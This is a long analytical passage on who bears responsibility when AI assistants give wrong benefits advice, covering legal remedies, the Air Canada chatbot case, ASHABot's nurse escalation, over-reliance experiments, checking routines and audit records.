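Suppose nobody catches the error, and the assistant drafts an answer from the page that still gives 58 cents a mile. The caseworker opens the link, sees the same figure, and tells the 67-year-old client that her trips to the clinic cost too little to count, so she doesn't claim them. A year later, a friend tells her she could have had the $150 deduction all along. SNAP benefits generally rise by about 30 cents for each dollar that net income falls, so the advice has probably cost her about $45 a month, or $540 over the year.

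The client's chance of getting the $540 back depends mostly on who gave the advice and whether any law allows someone to pay her. How carefully the caseworker worked makes little difference. That is a matter for the caseworker, her employer and the supplier, who could settle it without the client receiving any money.

### A bus driver and an old form

In the leading American case, a human adviser made much the same error. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, drew a federal disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. Recipients lost the pension if they earned at least 80% of the current pay for their old job. Until 1982 they had to reach that limit two years in a row, but Congress then cut this to one year. In 1986 Richmond had a chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist described the old two-year rule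 and gave him an outdated official form that contained the same rule. Richmond earned $19,936 that year and lost six months' pension, worth $3,993.

In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Richmond argued that the government should have to stand by its advice, a doctrine called estoppel. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority refused because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when a law authorises them, and the law denied Richmond a pension for the months in dispute. If wrong advice could override a statute, officials could, by mistake or on purpose, spend money that Congress had withheld. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument a red herring, because in his view Congress had already funded the pension programme as a whole and the dispute was only about the rules for running it.

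Agencies have applied the Richmond decision strictly. GAO, Congress's audit office, cited it when a man seeking credit for his military service said he had relied on wrong advice. He still had to pay the interest that had built up from 1985 to 1991. OPM, the personnel office that had won the case, later relied on the decision in a dispute over annual leave.

The U.S. Supreme Court also feared that liability would lead agencies to give less advice, and that people who couldn't afford a lawyer would suffer most. This worry is reasonable when hundreds of thousands of employees each make occasional mistakes. It is less convincing when an assistant repeats an error from one old page, because the agency can prevent further claims by correcting the page. But the page may mislead hundreds of clients before anyone notices, so a single error could also cost far more than Richmond's $3,993.

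The 67-year-old has a better case than Richmond in one respect. The law denied him the money, whereas she met the other conditions for the deduction and only failed to claim it. But claiming is also a legal condition, and in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) the Court had already ruled against a Social Security claimant who didn't file a written application in time. Congress responded in 1989 with a rule that applies to Social Security. If wrong information from the agency's staff keeps someone from applying, the agency treats her as having applied on the day she received the information, or on the day she became eligible if that was later.

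That would be a good remedy for any missed deadline, but it covers only advice from Social Security staff. SNAP has a narrower rule that requires a state to restore up to 12 months of benefits lost through its own agency's error. If a county worker had given the 67-year-old the same advice, she could have argued for most or all of her $540. But the advice came from a non-profit's caseworker, so the county made no error. Richmond had a similar problem at his first appeal, where the board pointed out that the officials who misled him worked for the Navy, not the pension office. The client might be able to sue the non-profit for negligence, but few lawyers would take a case over $540.

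### Three British routes

An official relying on an assistant's draft might wrongly tell a British pensioner that he can't get Pension Credit, a top-up for pensioners on low incomes. If he learns the truth a year later and applies, the Department for Work and Pensions can backdate his claim by only three months, so he loses nine months of payments.

The pensioner could go to court and argue that the department created a legitimate expectation. Under this principle, a public body may have to keep a clear promise even after it changes its mind. In 1999, the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, could stay in a particular home for life. But the pensioner has no promise to enforce, because the official told him he would get nothing. Even if she had wrongly told him that he qualified, a court would be very unlikely to order a payment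 that the statute doesn't allow, so he would probably go unpaid, as Richmond did.

The principle is more useful where the law leaves the agency a choice. A claimant normally has one month to ask the department to reconsider a benefit decision, but the department can accept a later request for a good reason, such as an official having given the wrong date. Courts also expect the original statement to have been clear and unqualified, which creates a trade-off for designers. An assistant that answers "yes, provided that..." is less likely to mislead a client, but it gives the client less to rely on in court.

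The pensioner's second route is to complain, first to the department and then to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates whether maladministration has caused injustice. Maladministration includes carelessness, delay and misleading advice, even if the department broke no law. The ombudsman can recommend compensation but can't order it. In March 2024 the ombudsman found that the department had been too slow to write to women born in the 1950s about the rise in their State Pension age, and suggested payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each. In December 2024 ministers accepted the finding of maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay.

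For an individual mistake, the pensioner's best hope is probably the department's discretionary payment scheme, which can compensate people for benefit lost through its maladministration. His nine months of lost benefit fit this description well, but the scheme gives him no right to the money, and he would need to show what the official told him. If the wrong advice came from a charity such as Citizens Advice, he would have to seek redress from the charity, because it can't bind the department and the ombudsman generally doesn't investigate it.

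### Why the Air Canada case doesn't carry over

A company can find it harder to avoid responsibility for its software's mistakes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could travel first and apply within 90 days, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him.

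In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal decision from British Columbia, Rivers (2024) rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, calling it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Going by the fares listed in the decision, two addition errors made the damages C$20 too low.

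The case carries little weight as precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also argued its side badly. It claimed its contract terms protected it but never produced them.

Even a stronger precedent would be of limited use against a public body. Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, and a person claiming a benefit has no such relationship with an agency. Air Canada was also free to pay, whereas an agency may have no legal power to do so. In the United States, the statute that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs excludes claims for misrepresentation, the kind of claim Moffatt won on.

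Part of the reasoning should still apply to public bodies. An agency that publishes a chatbot has no better claim than Air Canada to treat it as a separate entity, and a link under a wrong answer doesn't make the error the client's fault. With decision support, though, the agency can more plausibly blame the officer, who was supposed to open the link, than it could blame the chatbot or the client.

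### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, while the system's reputation survives. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects that the blame passed over the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

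The caseworker who opens the link and sees 58 cents is in a similar position, because the only check available to her has confirmed the wrong answer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the same point with the example of a nurse who takes the blame for not noticing that a chatbot has recommended unsuitable medicines.

These arguments rest mainly on a few famous accidents and press coverage of them. Wrong advice about a benefit seldom makes the news, and nobody appears to have counted how often public bodies discipline staff for errors that began with an assistant. But the Post Office Horizon scandal is a recent warning from Britain, which the MP Allison Gardner mentions in a foreword to Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls in accounts kept by faulty software. Their contracts made them answer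 for the shortfalls, although they couldn't inspect the system that produced the figures. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, but the branch managers too were fully responsible for results they had little means of checking.

### Is the official really responsible?

Public bodies that adopt these tools usually promise that the official will stay responsible for the answer. There is a good case for this. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that accountability depends on people who respond to penalties, which software does not. A named official gives the client someone to go back to, has a reason to read the draft, and makes it harder for the agency to blame "the system".

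*Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, reports the case of a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. The participant who recounted the case said the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker hadn't read the summary. She could check it against the assessment in front of her, but an adviser who asks about an unfamiliar benefit often can't check the answer this way.

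The promise also changes an old bargain in public service. Schmitz and Bryson explain that officials give up much of their discretion and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. An officer who applied the manual correctly was protected from blame even if the manual was wrong. If her agency now tells her to use the assistant and keep the queue moving, but treats every draft as her own work, she loses that protection without regaining her discretion.

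Responsibility requires enough knowledge to recognise an error and enough control to prevent it. *Don't blame me* (2026) recommends that designers support both when they want human oversight to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. The experiment behind this advice involved a support system that was sometimes wrong and limited what the overseer could do. The experimental conditions did not change how responsible participants held the AI or its developer. Responsibility therefore may not pass to a system's developers just because its overseer has fewer options, so somebody has to assign it.

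It helps to separate explaining an error from taking the blame for it. The officer can always reasonably have to explain what she did, correct the advice and help the client to claim. Blame, with any effect on her job, is defensible only if she could have done better in the case at hand:

- She could open the source, and it contradicted the draft or failed to support it.
- She knew the relevant facts about the client, or knew which ones to ask for.
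- She had time to check, and no target penalised her for using it.
- She could reject the draft on her own authority.
- Her employer had told her beforehand which checks it expected.

The caseworker who relied on the 58-cent page made the expected check and found nothing wrong, so she should explain the error but not take the blame for it. She would be to blame if she had plenty of time to open a cited source about travel to work, but told the 45-year-old neighbour to claim without reading it.

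Safety investigators often ask whether a competent colleague in the same position would have made the same mistake. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered incorrectly more than four times in five, so under those conditions this test would excuse most of them. But an office where nobody reads the drafts could use it to excuse everyone. A better test is whether a colleague who had time to make the checks the employer asked for, and made them, would have caught the error. If so, the officer bears some responsibility. If not, disciplining the officer won't help the next client, who will get the same wrong draft from somebody else.

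### What the agency can't pass down

The agency controls everything on that list except the officer's own effort. It chose the tool and the documents, and it decides how many staff to employ and what to reward them for. The division below applies these points to the five kinds of error in the medical-travel example.

| What went wrong | Officer | Agency | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page was out of date | Not to blame unless she knew the new rule | Keeps the documents current | Responsible only if its contract includes upkeep |
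| The passage had lost its condition | To blame only if her employer had told her to read around the cited lines | Tests the tool on its own rules before use | Keeps conditions attached when splitting text |
| The draft garbled a correct source | Should catch it if she had time to open the link | Allows time for checking | Keeps such errors below an agreed rate |
| A fact about the client was missing | Should ask if she knew that it mattered | Trains staff in what to ask | Makes the tool ask for missing facts |
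| The citation didn't support the claim | Should catch it if she had time to open the link | Watches for repeated faults | Checks citations against claims |

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide for American benefit agencies, recommends documenting, for each kind of decision, who is responsible and how far staff may depart from the tool's output. It also recommends increasing staff time as the number of automated outputs grows, and not rewarding speed. India's index of ministries does reward speed, since a prompt but wrong reply can score about as well as a correct but late one.

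They also want senior staff to deal with recurring errors. Their example is a system that regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need. Frontline staff could correct each case by hand, but someone with more authority should fix the system. By the same logic, a caseworker who reports the 58-cent page has done her part, and if the page is still there a month later, the next wrong answer is the agency's fault. The guide suggests that managers also investigate if staff suddenly overrule the tool less often, because the tool may have improved or people may have stopped reading.

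All this costs money. Mackenzie-Gray Scott points out that checking an AI system's output can take up the time the system was meant to save, and that the public may have to spot the errors instead. An agency that can't afford the checking can restrict the assistant to questions where a mistake would do little harm, or not use it at all, but it can't make up for missing checks by declaring its officers responsible.

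The client shouldn't have to wait while these parties argue. Where the law permits, the agency should compensate her first and settle afterwards how much each party owes. Legislatures could make this easier by extending the Social Security rule of 1989 to other benefits, and to advice from organisations that use an assistant the agency has approved. The agency may resent paying for some errors made by other organisations, but it would also have a strong reason to keep its published guidance up to date. An outdated reference page caused the error in the 58-cent case.

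### What the contract decides

In most cases the supplier owes the client nothing directly, so its responsibility is limited to what the agency wrote into the contract. Mackenzie-Gray Scott observes that accountability for an AI system's errors tends to pass from the company that provides it to the organisation that uses it. A standard contract can easily do this by disclaiming the accuracy of the output or capping the supplier's liability at the fees paid.

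Nevada's contract for unemployment appeals goes further by setting a 90% accuracy target. But a supplier that meets the target has done what it promised. Unless another clause covers the remaining wrong drafts, the state is responsible for them, and any that nobody catches will carry the referee's signature.

Such a target is more useful if it separates serious errors from trivial ones and the agency measures it on its own questions. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the underlying model, since newer models sometimes score worse on benefit questions, and let the agency keep the old model until it has tested the new one. It should set a deadline for fixing reported faults and make the supplier pay for missing it. A supplier can reasonably refuse responsibility for documents it didn't choose or officers it doesn't manage, and it will probably charge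 more for any risk it accepts.

Some assistants have no outside supplier that can be held to a contract. The French state built Albert for its own public service counters, and a British government unit helped to build Caddy for the charity Citizens Advice. In such cases, the organisation using the tool needs a written agreement on who repairs faults and who pays for the damage they cause. Without one, a local Citizens Advice office could have to answer to a client for faults in software it neither bought nor built.

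## Training and checking habits: what the cases share and where they differ

It is better for an office to catch a wrong answer before the client hears it, whoever bears the consequences. All the offices covered so far rely on a person to do this, but they differ in who does the checking and what that person checks against. The table below compares them and adds ASHABot, an assistant for community health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan, because its designers arranged for experts to answer questions that its documents don't cover.

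| Case | Who asks | Who checks | When | Against what | If the documents hold no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles chatbot | Caseworker | The same caseworker | Before she advises the client | The quotation and link under the answer | The tool replies that it doesn't know, or links to the topic |
| Caddy, as tested | Adviser, often a trainee | Supervisor | Before the adviser sees the draft | The linked pages and her own knowledge | The supervisor can answer in her comments |
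| Albert at France Services | Counter adviser | The same adviser | While the visitor waits | The cited official documents | Unpublished |
| Nevada appeals (planned) | Nobody; the tool drafts after each hearing | Appeals referee | Before she issues the ruling | The cited law, the transcript and her memory of the hearing | Unpublished |
| Indian grievances (no drafting tool yet) | Grievance officer | The officer, then a second official if the person appeals | Before closure, and again on appeal | The complainant's records | The officer investigates, as now |
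| ASHABot | Community health worker | The health worker, if anyone | Before she advises the family | Handbooks, nurses or doctors | Nurses reply, and software combines their replies |

In Los Angeles and France, the person who checks the draft didn't know the answer herself, so she depends heavily on the source on her screen. Caddy's supervisor and Nevada's referee know the rules better. But a draft can get either the rule or the person's circumstances wrong, and the supervisor can check only the rule because she hasn't met the client. The referee and the grievance officer can check both, as can a caseworker who asks the client the right questions.

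The last column is the least documented. A tool that declines to answer can't mislead anyone, but the worker still has to help the client.

### ASHABot's nurses

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, who visit households in their communities and advise on pregnancy, childcare and vaccination. They start with three to four weeks of training. Their supervisors, nurse-midwives with 18 months of training, each cover several villages. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) covers a trial in Rajasthan in which 20 health workers and 15 nurses used the assistant for three and a half months.

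A health worker sends ASHABot a question on WhatsApp, in Hindi, by text or voice. The software searches a store of government guidelines and training handbooks, and GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. If the store holds no answer, the software replies "I don't know" and forwards her question to several nurses. Once at least three relevant replies arrive, the model sends the health worker the most common answer. If there is a tie, the software asks more nurses. A doctor on the research team must approve an answer before it enters the store and can be used for later questions.

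Combining replies makes sense when the experts have limited training. If each of three nurses is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But nurses who took the same course may share the same mistake. One health worker doubted ASHABot's correct advice that women should take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse, who confirmed her mistaken belief that women should take them at night after food. If most nurses believe that, a vote will return the wrong answer, backed by three nurses. The doctor's approval can keep the error out of the store, but the health worker will already have received the nurses' answer.

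In practice, the nurses rarely sent enough replies for a vote. The health workers asked 1,612 clinical questions, and ASHABot couldn't answer 264 of them. Only 19 of these got a combined answer, on average 58.6 hours after the question. By then the health workers had usually found an answer elsewhere. The nurses averaged 2.3 replies per question, just short of the three required, so many of their replies presumably never reached the person who had asked.

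ASHABot sent nurses 6,915 invitations to answer a question, and they accepted 1,491 of them, or 22%. They told the researchers that they got nothing for the extra work and that some of the questions were too basic. Some feared putting their ignorance on record. Others couldn't answer because the question left out a detail they needed, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn, and ASHABot gave them no way to ask for it.

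Microsoft researchers helped build the tool, and the company's later account, *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*, reports that 869 health workers had joined and that the nurses' combined answers come back "within hours". The nurses may have become faster, but the account gives no average response time.

Caddy's supervisors answered in about four minutes. Answering advisers was already part of their job, whereas the nurses had to fit ASHABot's questions around their clinic work. An office that wants to escalate questions therefore needs someone on duty to answer them. ASHABot could also pass on the first nurse's reply, marked as one person's view, but even a single nurse took about 31 hours on average to reply, which is too long for a client waiting at a counter.

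Escalation also misses the most dangerous errors, because it starts only when the tool declines to answer. Before the main study, field workers asked ASHABot 374 questions. It declined to answer 75, answered 17 incompletely and got 9 wrong. Nurses would have received the 75 declined questions but none of the 9 answered wrongly. Three of those errors came from inconsistencies in the government-approved documents, so checking the source might not have exposed them either.

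### How double-checking faded

The health workers trained for about 15 minutes in groups of two to five. A field worker showed them how to ask questions, warned them that the answers might occasionally be wrong, and encouraged them to report mistakes and ask their nurse when unsure.

At first, many users checked ASHABot by asking questions they already knew the answers to, or by comparing its answers with handbooks and doctors' advice. The answers kept being right, so these users gradually stopped checking. Some came to trust ASHABot more than their nurse, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry.

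This is an understandable response to a fairly accurate tool, but a few trial questions are a poor test of it. If a tool is right 90% of the time, about a third of the people who try ten questions will see no mistake (0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35). The true share is probably higher, because people test a tool on familiar questions, which tend to be easier.

After two months, Ramjee and colleagues interviewed 18 of the health workers. Only one recalled answers that clashed with what she knew, and ASHABot was right both times. Over the whole trial, it answered about 1,350 clinical questions from its documents. If 3% of these answers were wrong, as in the field workers' test, there were about 40 errors. There may have been more, since two doctors who reviewed samples of answers gave them average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. The researchers don't report how many wrong answers reached families, but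 the interviews suggest that health workers noticed few, if any.

### What a check is worth

Suppose an assistant is wrong in a share *e* of its answers, and the worker corrects a share *c* of those. The share of all answers that are wrong drafts passed on to clients is

*e* × (1 − *c*)

Nava's chatbot was wrong on 15% of the multiple-choice questions, and the Los Angeles caseworkers answered correctly after 18.5% of its wrong suggestions. That leaves about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions (15 × 0.815). Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so the caseworkers may have recognised fewer than 18.5% of the errors. The chatbot was wrong on 24% of open questions, which would leave about 20 wrong answers per hundred if caseworkers corrected its errors at the same rate.

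| Share of wrong drafts corrected | Wrong drafts that reach clients, per hundred answers (tool wrong in 15%) | The same (tool wrong in 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 |
| 18.5%, as in Los Angeles | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agency can reduce the figure by buying a better tool or by improving the checks. An office with the weaker tool would need staff who corrected about 73% of its errors to match the last-column figure for the better tool with Los Angeles-style checking. Nobody has shown that frontline staff can do that routinely.

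The table counts only wrong drafts that get through. Staff can also reject a right draft and give a wrong answer of their own, as the Los Angeles caseworkers often did. If they do this with a share *r* of the right drafts, the total is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*

When the tool is wrong in 15% of answers, there are 85 right drafts for every 15 wrong ones. If staff turn one more percentage point of the right drafts into wrong answers, they cancel the benefit of correcting 5.7 more points of the wrong ones (85 ÷ 15). Suppose a stern warning led staff to correct another 20% of wrong drafts. That would remove three errors per hundred answers, but the gain would vanish if staff also spoiled an extra 3.5% of right drafts. General suspicion is a poor substitute for checking, because a caseworker who doubts a right draft and looks up the rule loses only time.

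Staff also can't correct errors that appear in the source they check against. If 5 of the 15 wrong drafts come from outdated pages, like the one with the 58-cent mileage rate, a worker who reads every cited passage perfectly will still pass on those five, and so will a supervisor who opens the same link. Two people who each catch half of the errors independently would let only about 4 of 15 through, but if they both miss the same errors, the second check catches nothing the first one missed.

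### What helps people reject a wrong draft

The Dutch civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's earlier experiment deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert, but they might have followed a mistaken colleague as readily as a mistaken algorithm. The experiment also took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm harmed families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants warier than usual.

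According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), how much people over-rely on automated output appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for the result. The experiments below mostly involved students or members of the public, or tasks unlike benefits-office work, so the direction of their results is more useful here than the exact figures.

**Displayed sources.** The most relevant experiment is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow right answers more often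 and wrong answers less often.

When Theta was wrong, people who saw only sources answered 31.8% of questions correctly, against 17.2% for people who saw only an explanation. With a tool that is wrong in 15% of answers, those rates would leave about 10 wrong answers per hundred with sources and 12 with an explanation. Sources helped, but more than two-thirds of the tool's errors still led to wrong answers. A grounded assistant usually shows both sources and an explanation, which have opposite effects when the answer is wrong. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, so an interface that highlighted contradictions might help.

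*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) offers similar evidence. Participants tended to judge correct statements as more accurate when they came with citations, and incorrect statements as less accurate. But the experiment measured these judgments, and a caseworker who doubts a draft may still use it when the queue is long.

The effort of checking probably explains much of this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Checking a draft against a one-line quotation beside it takes less effort, but confirming the mileage rate is about as much work as answering the question unaided.

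Some systems make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, a kind of design psychologists call cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, it reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations did. But it also cites a study in which three versions of the method made no difference when 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The method failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

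The Los Angeles results suggest that answering first might help at a counter when questions are easy. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on these questions, which caseworkers could usually answer unaided. A caseworker who had written down her own answer would at least notice that the suggestion conflicted with it and have a reason to open the source. On hard questions, her first answer would usually be wrong and might lead her to reject a good draft. Nobody appears to have tested this with caseworkers.

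She should also keep her first answer out of the question she types, for example by asking "Can she deduct this?" rather than "She can't deduct this, can she?" In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their value for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, apparently because the model repeated their reasoning instead of correcting it.

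A related idea is to replace the single draft with evidence for and against each possible answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes this approach to Miller (2023), who called it Evaluative AI. For the 45-year-old neighbour, the screen would show the line that allows transport costs next to the condition that limits them to elderly or disabled members. This could prevent the lost-condition error, provided the search found both passages.

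In the survival task, training participants to write better prompts improved the AI's advice by reducing how often the model copied their mistakes, but some errors still spread.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play the part of a language model in training. The 141 people who took it scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire than the 133 in the control group (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both sessions discussed AI's limitations. By the calculation above, a general loss of trust is something to avoid. The experiment was about persuasion, so it doesn't show whether trained people would spot more errors in a draft about benefits.

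Double-checking declined despite ASHABot's short warning, and without an untrained comparison group we can't tell whether the warning slowed the decline. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban conclude that it isn't yet clear what training or competencies reviewers in benefit agencies need. They recommend that agencies monitor whether their chosen approach works and keep training staff after the launch.

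I expect practice with realistic errors to work better than a lecture on AI. Trainees would get a mix of sound and faulty drafts, look for the faults with the sources open, and then learn what they had missed. This would train the skill they need at the counter, and the trainer could use the sound drafts to identify anyone who was rejecting everything. The idea would be easy to test by training half of the staff this way and giving both halves the same set of drafts a month later.

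### A routine for the counter

The errors in the medical-travel example suggest a routine of five steps. The evidence behind them is uneven.

| Step | Errors it can catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the deciding facts in the question | A missing fact about the client | Models did much better on SNAP questions when they could ask for such facts; no test with staff |
| Open the cited passage | A garbled figure, a citation that doesn't support the claim | Displayed sources reduced over-reliance in experiments, but only partly |
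| Check the date and place | An outdated page, another state's rule | Reasonable, but untested |
| Look for exceptions | A condition that the draft has lost | Reasonable, but untested |
| Ask a colleague or decline when unsure | Doubts that remain after the other steps | Indirect; ASHABot shows that it fails if nobody is available |

For the 67-year-old, the caseworker might type: "A CalFresh client in Los Angeles County, aged 67, drives her own car 60 miles a month to a clinic. She has no other medical costs, and nobody reimburses her. Can her household deduct the travel?" The caseworker leaves out the client's name and her own guess at the answer.

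To write this, she has to know that age and reimbursement matter. Gosciak and colleagues suggest shared collections of effective prompts, mainly to save caseworkers time. An office could turn these into a short form for each topic, so that a caseworker who picked "medical costs" would have to fill in age, disability benefits, who travels and who pays. But a question this detailed may bring the tool under the EU AI Act's stricter rules.

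She then opens the cited passage and looks for a sentence that supports the draft. If she can't find one, she shouldn't use the draft. This step alone won't catch the outdated mileage rate.

The date and place check has to cover more than the date at the top of the page. A rate, an income limit or a deadline can change while the surrounding text stays the same, so the caseworker should compare each figure or date that decides the answer with the latest notice from the body that sets it. For the mileage rate, she needs both the tax authority's notice and the state letter. If she can't find them, she should at least realise that she doesn't know enough to tell the client no.

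She looks for exceptions by reading the whole provision from the start and watching for "unless", "except" and "only if". In the medical-travel rule, this leads her to the opening condition, which rules out the 45-year-old neighbour.

If she is still unsure, she asks a colleague or tells the client she will find out and call back. Some questions need a colleague from the start. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models on case notes from a Canadian child welfare agency in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. The models could help track a family's progress towards agreed goals, but they missed developments that took a social worker's training and judgement to recognise. Those were the cases in which staff most wanted help. A colleague is useful only if she looks at the facts afresh, because one who just reads the draft may make the same mistake.

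The ICO suggests checklists for people who review AI decisions, though its guidance cites no test of them. The main objection to checklists is the time they take. If the full routine took two minutes per question, a worker with 20 questions a day would spend 40 minutes on it, and the offices that use these tools tend to be short-staffed already.

An office could ask for all five steps only where an error would harm the client most, especially before a worker tells a client not to claim, because no later check is likely to catch that mistake. For a question about opening hours or where to find a form, opening the link is enough. This rule is easier to apply than one based on how hard a question looks, because workers know when they are about to tell a client not to claim.

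### New staff who learn with the assistant

Chen and colleagues expect tools like Nava's to help newer staff in particular, but newer staff may also be the least able to correct the drafts. An experienced caseworker may recognise a wrong draft because she once had to look up the rule, while someone who starts with the assistant may never look it up.

There is no direct evidence yet on frontline staff. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on knowledge work in which people using fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. If that holds in a benefits office, a new adviser's confidence will be a poor sign that she is ready to work unsupervised. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) cites a review that links over-reliance on AI dialogue systems with weaker critical thinking and analytical reasoning.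 It adds that students who know more about AI tend to verify more. These are associations, and weaker students may rely on AI more to begin with.

ASHABot, however, offers some evidence that an assistant can help staff learn. Health workers reported that it helped them revise old training and learn about new topics, and one said that she could now answer questions at the monthly training sessions. More than half of their messages were follow-up questions that ASHABot suggested and they tapped to send, and they found it hard to think of such questions themselves. But nobody tested what they knew before and after using it. Some of the nurses also learned by looking up answers to questions they couldn't answer immediately, a step that a trainee may skip when an assistant gives her a finished draft.

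If staff lose skill, they would gradually become worse at catching the assistant's errors, which the agency relies on them to do. Suppose a tool gives wrong answers 15% of the time and staff correct half of them, so that 7.5 wrong answers per hundred reach clients. Over a few years, people who learned with the assistant replace the older staff, and the share corrected falls to a quarter. About 11 wrong answers per hundred then reach clients, although the tool is no worse. To get back to 7.5, the agency would need a tool that was wrong only 10% of the time. Improvements in the models may well be large enough to make up for the lost skill, but the agency would then be using them only to keep more errors from reaching clients than before.

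Offices can protect the skill with modest effort. New staff could answer a few real questions each week from the official sources before seeing the assistant's draft, then compare the two. When no client is waiting, Caddy's supervisors could sometimes ask a trainee to propose her own answer. Both exercises use the answer-first idea for learning, where a wrong first attempt does no harm.

To find out whether it works, an office could give new staff a short test without the assistant when they start, after three months and after a year, and compare their results with those of colleagues who learned the job before the tool arrived. The results matter even if the assistant is very accurate, because the ICO suggests that organisations keep the option of returning to manual work if an AI system fails, and they can do so only if enough staff can still find and apply a rule unaided.

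## Records and audits that let an error be traced

Even well-trained staff will pass on some wrong drafts. When a client complains, someone has to find out what happened, and often the only evidence is what the office stored at the time. Asking the assistant the same question again does little to show what it said before, because the documents may have changed, the supplier may have replaced the model, and even the same model can give a different answer.

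### What the record has to hold

An audit trail is a record that lets someone reconstruct an answer. Suppose the 67-year-old client asked about her trips to the clinic on 6 July 2026, and the assistant used the page that still gives 58 cents a mile. A complete record would contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question as typed | Client aged 67 drives her own car 60 miles a month to a clinic, has no other medical costs, and nobody reimburses her. Can her household deduct the travel? |
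| Passages retrieved | The text on medical mileage, with the date of that version |
| Model and instructions | The version of the model, the prompt and the search settings |
| Draft | No, because 60 miles at 58 cents is $34.80, which is under $35 |
| Officer's changes | None; she opened the link |
| Approver | None required |
| Final advice and reason | Told the client not to claim, because her costs are under $35 |

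Chat software can easily store the question and the draft answer. The source passages are easier to lose, because many systems keep only a link to a page that may later change. The office needs to keep the text itself, which it can do by storing each version of a page once and putting only an identifier in each answer's record, much as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* suggests for data sets.

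The final advice is the hardest field to fill because the caseworker usually gives it aloud. If she forgets a condition or decides against the draft, the software doesn't record it. She has to note the advice in the case file, with the reference number of the assistant's record.

When a supervisor approves drafts, as in Caddy's trial, the record also needs her name, her comments and the time. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that organisations tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when they need to show a named reviewer, her authority and a record of what happened.

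### A complaint after four months

On 6 November the client learns that she could have had the deduction, and complains. By then she has lost about $180. The investigator first reads the question and finds the client's age and mileage there, so the caseworker left out nothing important. The draft and the stored passage both use a rate of 58 cents, so the model copied its source correctly. The investigator then compares the passage with the rate in force on 6 July, 76 cents, and finds that the page was out of date. The caseworker had opened the link and passed on what the source supported, so whoever maintains the document store has to answer for the error.

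Other entries would have led the investigator elsewhere.

| What the investigator finds | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The question gives no age or benefit history | A fact was missing |
| The stored passage lists travel but not the condition above it | The software split the rule in the wrong place |
| The right passage was in the store that day, but not among those retrieved | The search missed it |
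| The passage gives $150 and the draft gives $120 | The model garbled a correct source |
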